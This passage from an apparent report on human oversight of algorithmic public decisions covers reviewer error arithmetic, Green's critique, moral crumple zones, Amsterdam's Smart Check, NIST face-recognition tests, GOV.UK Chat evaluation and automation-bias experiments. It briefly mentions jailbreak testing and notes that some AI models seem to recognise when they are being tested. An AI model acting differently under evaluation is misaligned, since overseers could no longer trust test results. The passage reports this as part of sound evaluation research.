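The reviewers correct 30 of the system's 50 errors, but they also overturn 95 of its 950 right recommendations, so the total rises from 50 errors to 115. Although they are six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, they more than double the number of errors. The system makes 19 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so overturning 10% of the right ones adds more errors than correcting 60% of the wrong ones removes.

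The condition for benefit follows from comparing the two groups. If e is the tool's error rate, reviewers correct a share e × H of all cases and spoil a share (1 − e) × F. They reduce the number of errors only if

e × H > (1 − e) × F

Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. In the example, 30 out of 125 (24%) are right. With a hit rate of 60%, the false override rate would have to fall below about 3.2% for review to reduce errors. The same reviewers would also reduce errors if the tool were wrong more than about 14% of the time.

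The condition becomes harder to meet as the tool improves. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, reviewers could meet it only by overturning no more than about 0.6% of the right ones. People also pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, so the hit rate may drop. In a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the related problem that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is working.

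The reviewers could also become more selective. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, they should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If the standard bell-curve model holds and their sensitivity stays the same, they would then override about 13% of wrong recommendations and 0.4% of right ones. Errors would fall from 50 to about 47 per 1,000 cases, which would hardly justify the reviewers' salaries. Changing when they override can't reduce errors further, so to do better the agency has to improve what they know.

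These figures assume that every override of a wrong output produces a right decision. This holds when the only options are to pay or refuse, but it may not when the reviewer has to set an amount or, as in the Polish job centres, choose among three categories. If only 80% of the overrides of wrong outputs led to the right decision, the reviewers would correct 24 errors instead of 30, and the total would be 121.

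The comparison is also with the tool alone. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. To test for synergy, Dana's agency would have to know how accurately its officials decide claims without the tool, which many agencies may never have measured.

No general figure for the reliability of human overseers can replace local measurement. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* says that no general assessment of their reliability is available. People show automation bias in some settings and algorithm aversion in others, preferring human predictions even when the algorithm's are more accurate.

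### When one error is worse than the other

Counting errors treats them as equally bad, but a claimant who wrongly loses rent support may lose their home, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money that it may recover. Let M be the harm from leaving a wrong recommendation in place and W the harm from wrongly overriding a right one. Review then reduces total harm if

e × H × M > (1 − e) × F × W

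In the example, the reviewers correct 30 wrongful refusals but cause 95 wrongful payments. They do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment. An agency could reasonably believe that it is, and accept more errors in total in order to have fewer wrongful refusals.

The weights also affect how cautious a reviewer should be. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as the opposite error, a reviewer should override a refusal when the evidence is just under five times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right, instead of 19 times. The same reviewers should override about 40% of wrong recommendations and 4% of right ones. They would still create more errors than they corrected, but would do less harm overall than with their original rates.

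The weights reverse when the system recommends payment. A reviewer who wrongly overrides that recommendation denies money to an eligible person, so review has to be more accurate to be worthwhile. If the agency doesn't choose the weights, each reviewer will apply their own.

### Choosing cases and keeping judgements separate

An agency can improve the balance between errors corrected and errors created by sending reviewers fewer cases. Suppose a check for conflicting income records picks out 200 of the 1,000 recommendations, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Reviewers with the same rates would correct 24 errors and create 16, so the total would fall from 50 to 42. Reviewing all 1,000 increased the total and took five times as much work.

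This depends on how well the check finds likely errors. A system that selects cases by its own confidence might miss Dana, because its calculation does not treat her high income as doubtful. The ten errors outside the selected group would also go uncorrected unless the agency separately sampled the unselected cases.

Alternatively, the official could judge the claim before seeing the tool's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

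With a tool that is right 95% of the time and officials who are each right 90% of the time, their formula gives about 19 errors per 1,000 claims, and 14% of claims need a second official. The arrangement beats the tool alone if each official is right more than about 81% of the time. Officials who are less accurate than the tool can still improve on it, because the decision is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong.

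Those figures assume that the tool and the two officials make independent mistakes. If both officials also read six weeks of back pay as a normal month's wage, they will agree with the tool and refuse Dana. The procedure also costs more, since an official has to assess every claim from scratch. But in all ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, which suggests that even imperfect independence was worth having. DWP preserves some independence by hiding the risk rating from the employee who reviews an advance.

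### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches rest on an untested belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

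Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that these policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions does little because many government tools already leave the final decision to an official, and an agency can comply by having an official rubber-stamp the output. Giving officials discretion to override the system does not help if they override it in the wrong cases. The policies that require meaningful human input do not define it, and Green doubts that the elements they mention, such as explanations of the output, would improve decisions.

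He based this on research from before 2022, much of it on simpler systems than agencies can now buy. In a more recent analysis that supports the central finding, Berger and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough.

Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 95% of cases, whereas the reviewers who raised errors to 115 agreed in only 87.5%. A regulator who judged reviewers by how often they overrode the tool would therefore prefer the worse ones.

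His second objection is that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use a score that may not change any. He thinks the court should have examined whether the tool was good enough and whether it belonged in sentencing at all.

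This objection does not depend entirely on the first. Even if a reviewer corrected every false match in a facial recognition system, people who object to mass surveillance would still object to the system, and better review might make it harder for them to oppose.

Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", in which the main check comes when an agency decides whether to adopt a system. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be prohibited outright. For other uses, the case for an algorithm would be stronger the more trustworthy it is and the less the decision depends on individual discretion. An agency could let a trustworthy algorithm largely make a decision that needs little discretion. It could not use an untrustworthy algorithm at all in a decision that needs a lot.

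If the agency wants a person to oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that people can do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council discusses a department's report at a public meeting before voting.

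In Dana's case, somebody would have tested the reviewers with misleading payslips before the tool affected her claim. M-25-21 does not require such a test or a public vote. However, Green's process would be slow, and elected bodies can approve poor tools, especially when the tools harm unpopular people.

### What review provides besides accuracy

The strongest reply to Green is that correcting errors is only one purpose of review. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify eight roles for a human in the loop, according to a summary by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values. These roles include protecting people's dignity, giving reasons for a decision, being accountable for it and slowing a process down.

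Each of these could matter to Dana even if review did not reduce the number of errors. She may want someone to hear her explanation about the back pay and answer it in a letter. A person who can process only 40 refusals a day also limits how many a faulty tool can issue before anyone notices the fault.

But these benefits depend on what the reviewer does. Someone who glances at the score and signs has not listened to Dana and cannot give her the real reason for the refusal. The agency can sometimes provide dignity and reasons without having a reviewer approve each recommendation. It could offer every claimant a conversation before a refusal takes effect, and let the official change the outcome only when the claimant provides new evidence. This might preserve most of the benefit with fewer false overrides.

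Another reply is that oversight can work when its conditions are met. Sterz and colleagues cite cases where operators caught a system's errors, and Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many wrong scores. He would allow such review where an agency has evidence for it. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an agency may rely on a reviewer until someone shows that review fails, or must first show that it works. Requiring evidence first is safer for high-stakes decisions, since the same reviewers can halve errors with one tool and double them with another.

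### Who takes the blame

Accountability is the hardest of these roles to defend, because a reviewer can be blamed without having had any real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises Elish's idea as protecting the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who absorbs the blame.

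*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) developed the concept from high-profile accidents and their media coverage. Such cases can show how people assign blame, but not how often they assign it wrongly. In one case, an Air France crash, the pilots had to take over from the automation in an emergency. Elish argues that people are bad at stepping in at the last minute, so a system that relies on them to do so sets them up to fail and then makes them responsible.

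Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers who used the system, and the police chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that the chief acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

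Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They define effective oversight as these three conditions plus fitting intentions. So an agency that denies its reviewers time and information makes them both less effective and less responsible, and cannot consistently treat them as the accountable party. More than one person can be responsible, including the managers who set up the review.

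People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash. This may make a powerless reviewer less inclined to look for errors.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and close interaction between a person and an AI. They argue that any choice among such arrangements involves an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the AI technically. Dana's reviewer acts once, at the end, so it is easy to find the name on the refusal but harder to trace the decisions of the people who chose the threshold, left irregular pay out of the test claims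 and allowed a few minutes for each file.

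## What tests before deployment can show

Whether a reviewer can improve on Dana's tool depends partly on how often the tool is wrong, which her agency has to find out before her claim arrives. The rules require tests of high-stakes systems but don't set the number of test cases. Agencies usually start with old records, where mistakes harm nobody, and move towards live cases, which give more realistic results but can cost people money when the tool is wrong.

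### From old records to a pilot

Developers measure a model's accuracy on past cases that they held back from training, because a model can score well on examples it learned from and still handle new ones badly. They compare its outputs on those cases with the recorded outcomes, so the result shows only how often the model agrees with past decisions, including any that officials got wrong.

Old cases may also be a different mix from new ones. Suppose a fraud model flags 70% of the applications that deserve a check and 30% of those that don't. If half the test cases deserve a check, 70% of its flags in the test will be right. If only 7% of new applications deserve one, about 15% of its flags on those will be right.

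Testers can also compare error rates between groups, such as men and women or people with regular and irregular pay. This can reveal a high error rate in one group that a low overall error rate hides. But the agency needs to know who belongs to which group, and it will find problems only in the groups it thinks to compare.

In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make the system fail. To test Dana's tool, they might split an ineligible claimant's wages across several payslips to see whether the score rises above 60. They try to "jailbreak" chatbots, which means tricking them into giving harmful or inappropriate answers. These tests can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none. Fraudsters may think of tricks that the testers didn't, and some recent AI models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them.

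An agency can next run the system silently on current cases while officials decide them as usual, without seeing its output. This lets the agency compare the system's output directly with the officials' decisions. However, someone has to establish which was right when the two disagree, and if investigators recheck only the cases the system flagged, they won't learn what it missed. Silent running also can't show how officials would react to the system's advice.

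A limited pilot uses the tool's output in real decisions for a small number of people or a short time, so it can show how the output affects those decisions. It can also expose practical faults, such as payslips that arrive too late for the tool to read them. But a pilot can harm the people in it, and it may be too small to reveal rare errors.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose Dana's agency checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the tool's true error rate were 1%, it would have a 99% chance of getting each claim right and a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting all 300 right. So the agency cannot rule out a 1% error rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

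More generally, if n random cases contain no error, the true error rate could still be about 3/n. The highest rate that remains plausible, p, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty clean cases leave room for an error rate of roughly 10%, and 3,000 leave room for 0.1%. An agency that decides a million claims a year could pass a test on 300 cases and still make 10,000 mistakes.

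The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble future ones and that the testers recognise errors. Three hundred claims from one quiet office wouldn't satisfy the first assumption, however carefully people checked them.

Small groups need their own samples. If 5% of claimants have irregular pay, a random sample of 300 claims will contain about 15 of theirs. Even if the tool gets all 15 right, its true error rate for this group could be as high as 18%. The agency would have to draw about 6,000 claims at random to get 300 from this group. It would be less work to pick 300 claims directly from people with irregular pay, then weight each group by its share of all claims when calculating the overall error rate.

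Comparing two groups also takes more cases than testers might expect. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 8% of eligible cleaners in a test and 3% of eligible office workers. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. With 400 in each, it would do so about one time in 500. An agency that tests 100 people from each group and reports "no significant difference" may have tested too few to detect one.

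### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran most of these tests on Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and the city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. Investigators could ask a flagged applicant for bank statements or visit their home, so a wrong flag was a serious intrusion even if the city later approved the claim.

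The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its test results, published these error rates for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
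| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The measures conflict because recorded outcomes differed between the groups. The percentages imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were recorded as worth investigating. When groups differ like this, making one measure more equal can make another less equal. The difference may partly reflect bias, because the recorded outcomes came from officials' judgements.

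Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that every group would face needless investigations at the same rate. It also measured its caseworkers' errors, which gave it a realistic standard for comparison. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom officials had found worth investigating, and more to Western ones. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose applications better than staff did.

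The city then piloted the corrected model in 2023 on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

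The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. The city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may disagree partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no current human results to compare it with.

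The small sample could also explain why the city called the bias analysis inconclusive. If the applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 18 more women than men. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be much less likely to arise by chance.

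The pilot probably performed poorly in part because the city set the threshold too low. Lighthouse Reports suspects this because more than half the training cases were "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of applications. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had corrected the model after seeing its earlier results, and a correction that works on the cases that prompted it may not work on new ones. A second silent run on new applications could have checked this without risk to anyone.

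The alderman responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy contract. The city went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them to be biased, and some of the people involved considered this inconsistent. But the tests were still useful because they exposed the problem before the model had screened applicants for years.

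The tests could not settle every objection, because at least one did not depend on error rates. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop in 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate to profile every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### What laboratory scores miss about police photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Companies submit their software as a sealed package, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that keeping the photographs secret matters because developers often lack access to the images their customers will search. Secrecy also stops developers from training their software on the test photographs.

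Face recognition has improved quickly. In 2021, even the more accurate algorithms often failed on more than 20% of photographs from self-service kiosks, where people hadn't posed carefully. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports more recent NIST results. In March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing pairs of mugshots missed one true match in 500 at a setting that allowed one false match in a million. In a separate test, the best system for identifying mugshots missed about one match in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa pictures. That is far better than in 2021, but the change of photograph still multiplied the errors by about 18.

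False matches also vary widely between groups. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. One leading algorithm had 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios between such narrow groups are less certain. NIST compares more than a billion pairs of photographs to measure false matches, but it has less data on these groups, and dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice was closer to a factor of 1.5. However, the higher figures come from an independent test, and one company's experience can't rule out larger gaps elsewhere.

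None of NIST's main test sets consists of the blurred, badly lit images that investigators take from security cameras. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) tried to fill this gap with computer-generated faces. It compared 167 faces, about half of which had a match, with a database of 167, and repeated the experiment 256 times while varying contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution. Missed matches rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original image quality, probably because degrading an image makes the face less similar to every face in the database. Both kinds of error were more common for women and Black people.

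This finding offers some reassurance to innocent people, but the experiment was easier than police work in important ways. The images were altered versions of faces in the database, so nobody had aged or changed their hair. Police databases can also hold millions of people, and a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger who resembles the suspect.

The software also used a threshold, rejecting any face that was not similar enough. Investigators often search without one. Grother and colleagues note that when police use face recognition to generate leads, the threshold is effectively zero and a person reviews a list of candidates. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that a search without a threshold always returns a most similar face, even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database. A low false match rate at a strict threshold is therefore little help in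 estimating how often the top candidate on a detective's list is innocent.

Confusing the two can have severe consequences. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) names misplaced confidence in surveillance images as one factor in documented wrongful arrests. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software suggested him as a match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests involving a false match in the United States by March 2026. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count without knowing how many searches police ran.

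*Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) calls for realistic benchmarks and for independent researchers to get secure access to data from real deployments. NIST's scores are still useful for choosing between vendors. But a police force deciding whether to run searches with a particular kind of photograph would need a test on photographs of that kind, showing people whose identities are known, including some who aren't in the database.

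### Testing GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat takes open-ended questions, so testers cannot simply compare its answers with recorded outcomes. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for evaluating it: whether an answer sticks to the official pages the system retrieved, addresses the question, is factually correct and is complete, and whether the system performs consistently and avoids inappropriate content. An answer can meet one criterion but fail another. For example, it can follow a retrieved page faithfully and still be wrong for the user because the system found the wrong page.

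Subject experts graded some of the chatbot's answers, and other language models also graded answers. Automated grading makes it practical to repeat the tests after every change, but a grading model may make the same mistakes as the chatbot, so testers need to compare its grades with the experts' regularly.

In the first public pilot, 10,136 people used a web version, and staff scored 1,084 questions and answers. In the second, 641 people had access to an app version for four weeks, and staff reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. The Government Digital Service reported in March 2026 that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. If the 90% comes from those 1,338 answers, the sampling error is less than two percentage points either way.

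Assessors marked strictly, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the answers they marked inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. However, the chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79% of the questions within its scope got an accurate answer.

A single accuracy figure for all topics can also hide weak areas. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, asked the GOV.UK chatbot common tax questions in May 2026 and got mixed results. It concluded that the tool could help people find official guidance but that its accuracy might still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Someone deciding whether to trust an answer about tax needs to know the chatbot's accuracy on tax questions, measured on a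 large enough sample.

Outsiders can now run some tests themselves, because the Open Data Institute is releasing questions and code for checking chatbots' answers about UK government services. However, developers can train their models on the questions in a public test. NIST avoids this problem by keeping its test photographs secret.

For security, the team commissioned adversarial testing from specialists, including the government's AI Security Institute. Pilot users also made 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, and none succeeded. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and at that rate someone who tried 500 times would probably succeed at least once. This limit applies only to attempts like those in the pilots, not to attempts by attackers who share successful methods online.

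The team then added another stage between pilot and launch. From 26 March 2026 the chatbot was available in the government's app without publicity, which let staff observe real use before they announced the chatbot in May, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

### When the agency buys the system

Amsterdam could retrain its own model, but many agencies buy theirs and can test only what the vendor lets them see. NIST's scores are a partial substitute, because companies choose whether to take part and may submit a prototype that differs from the product on sale. Updates can also make test results out of date. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's models, and its team can switch to new ones as they appear. The 90% figure applies to the version the team tested, so they have to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

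An agency can use its contract with a vendor to secure the access it needs for testing. In M-25-22, the 2025 memorandum on buying AI that accompanies M-25-21, OMB tells federal agencies to include terms that let them meet the minimum practices for high-impact AI. It also tells them to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. That restriction helps keep claims used in testing out of a vendor's training data.

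The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, added more specific terms in a new contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause took full effect on 19 October 2026 and that officials can add it to existing contracts. The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a large language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and can suspend the model's use at any time. Contractors must report within seven calendar days any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate.

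These terms would help an agency test a chatbot, but they have gaps. The right to run assessments applies to language models, so Dana's agency might have to negotiate separately for its scoring tool. Seven days is also long enough for a faulty update to affect thousands of claims. And the vendor has to recognise when a change has made things worse. An update could improve a model overall but make it worse at reading irregular payslips, which only the agency would be likely to test. The power to suspend the system is useful only if the agency can process its cases another way.

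Reactions to the clause were mixed. Earlier drafts had required AI to follow "unbiased AI principles", but GSA removed most of this language. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, in Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). Contractors must still, on request, provide documentation and testing methods related to those principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that the government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear.

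The objection matters in practice because a vendor can prepare for a test of whether answers about benefits are correct, but not for one whose standard depends on the official who applies it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, called the final version a significant improvement but thought officials might still use it to put political pressure on vendors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said some terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir, a data analysis company, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

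### Testing the model together with its reviewers

A test of the model alone can be enough to reject it. If Dana's tool refuses a third of eligible cleaners, her agency doesn't need to study its reviewers before sending the tool back. A good result is weaker evidence for accepting the tool, because the test measures the tool's error rate but not the reviewers' hit rate or false override rate. In the earlier example, one group of reviewers more than doubled the errors and a more selective group slightly reduced them, although both were checking a tool with the same test score.

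An agency also can't rely on testing a tool and its human reviewers separately and combining the results. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors in general may catch far fewer of the errors a particular tool makes. The Federation of American Scientists notes that face recognition is often more accurate than people and that its errors tend to occur on difficult faces, where people may be unable to correct them. The Policing Project, a research centre on police accountability, compares NIST's work to testing a racing car's engine, which cannot show how the car will perform on the track. When police use face recognition, the results also depend on the officer who chooses the photograph and the detective who reads the list of candidates.

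Users of a public chatbot are in a sense its reviewers, since they can check its answers against the official page. In the web pilot, the Government Digital Service watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each. This kind of test can show whether people complete tasks correctly with the chatbot's help. Participants also said they appreciated the links for checking answers. But people may appreciate a link without opening it, so a test of whether users catch errors would have to include some wrong answers and record who noticed them.

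Dana's agency could do the same in a pilot, but ordinary cases would contain too few errors for a precise estimate. Among 1,000 recommendations, only about 50 would be wrong. If reviewers overrode 30 of them, their true hit rate could be from about 46% to 72%. With 400 wrong recommendations, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The agency could reach that number by planting known errors, including misleading payslips like Dana's, and intercepting those cases before any letter went out. It would need to spread them over several months, because reviewers who see errors unusually often may check more carefully than they normally would.

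## Experiments on how reviewers respond to AI advice

Psychologists who study automation bias also plant errors, and they randomly assign the advice each person sees, so a large difference between groups probably comes from the advice. The experiments closest to government work have tested people who hire, lend, advise benefit claimants or identify military aircraft.

### Hiring and lending with an AI that discriminates

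In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums or repaid more money, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

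The researchers randomly assigned each professional to work alone, with a "generic" AI or with a "fair" AI. The generic AI used gender and nationality in its predictions, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI ignored both characteristics. The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people using the fair AI that relying on it would not.

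Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They followed neither closely, picking the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI's grades were two steps apart.

This weak influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and against Italians. With the fair AI, the difference between men and women disappeared, but bias about nationality did not decrease.

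The payments complicate the result because they rewarded participants for picking good performers, not for treating people fairly. Most participants would have earned more by consistently following either AI than by choosing for themselves, so someone who knowingly followed the discriminatory AI may simply have wanted the money. Real employers can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission team's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers alone.

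The experiment is also relevant to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. These professionals knew about a specific fault in their tool, which is more than a general awareness of bias, but they did not rely on the tool any less.

Another concern is that people accept advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But their analysis found that professionals' personal preferences affected their choices equally whether they used either AI or none. People who applied their own preferences and paid little attention to the AI would also appear to follow it more often when it shared those preferences.

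Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for selective acceptance in three earlier experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Members of the public were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. However, the civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually alert to it.

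### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

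On the easier images, where participants could check the features themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials with those images, including trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its recommendation 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

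The researchers think military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right, while civilians got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

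Cadets and civilians appeared equally likely to reject correct advice, in about 44% and 45% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because the study counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. Participants received AI advice in about four trials out of nine, so 702 civilians with five easier images each would produce about 1,560 trials with advice, close to the 1,592 the study analysed. The analysis therefore probably included many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

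Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets' trust as better calibrated. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way. Civilians hardly reacted. It makes sense to trust a tested system more if the tests were good, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other one. Cadets might therefore respond just as strongly to a vendor's exaggerated claims.

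Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general willingness to take advice.

### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP, the US food benefit, but government staff decide the applications. Unlike the cadets, who classified unfamiliar silhouettes, the caseworkers answered questions about rules they use at work.

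Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
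| 96–100% | 76% |

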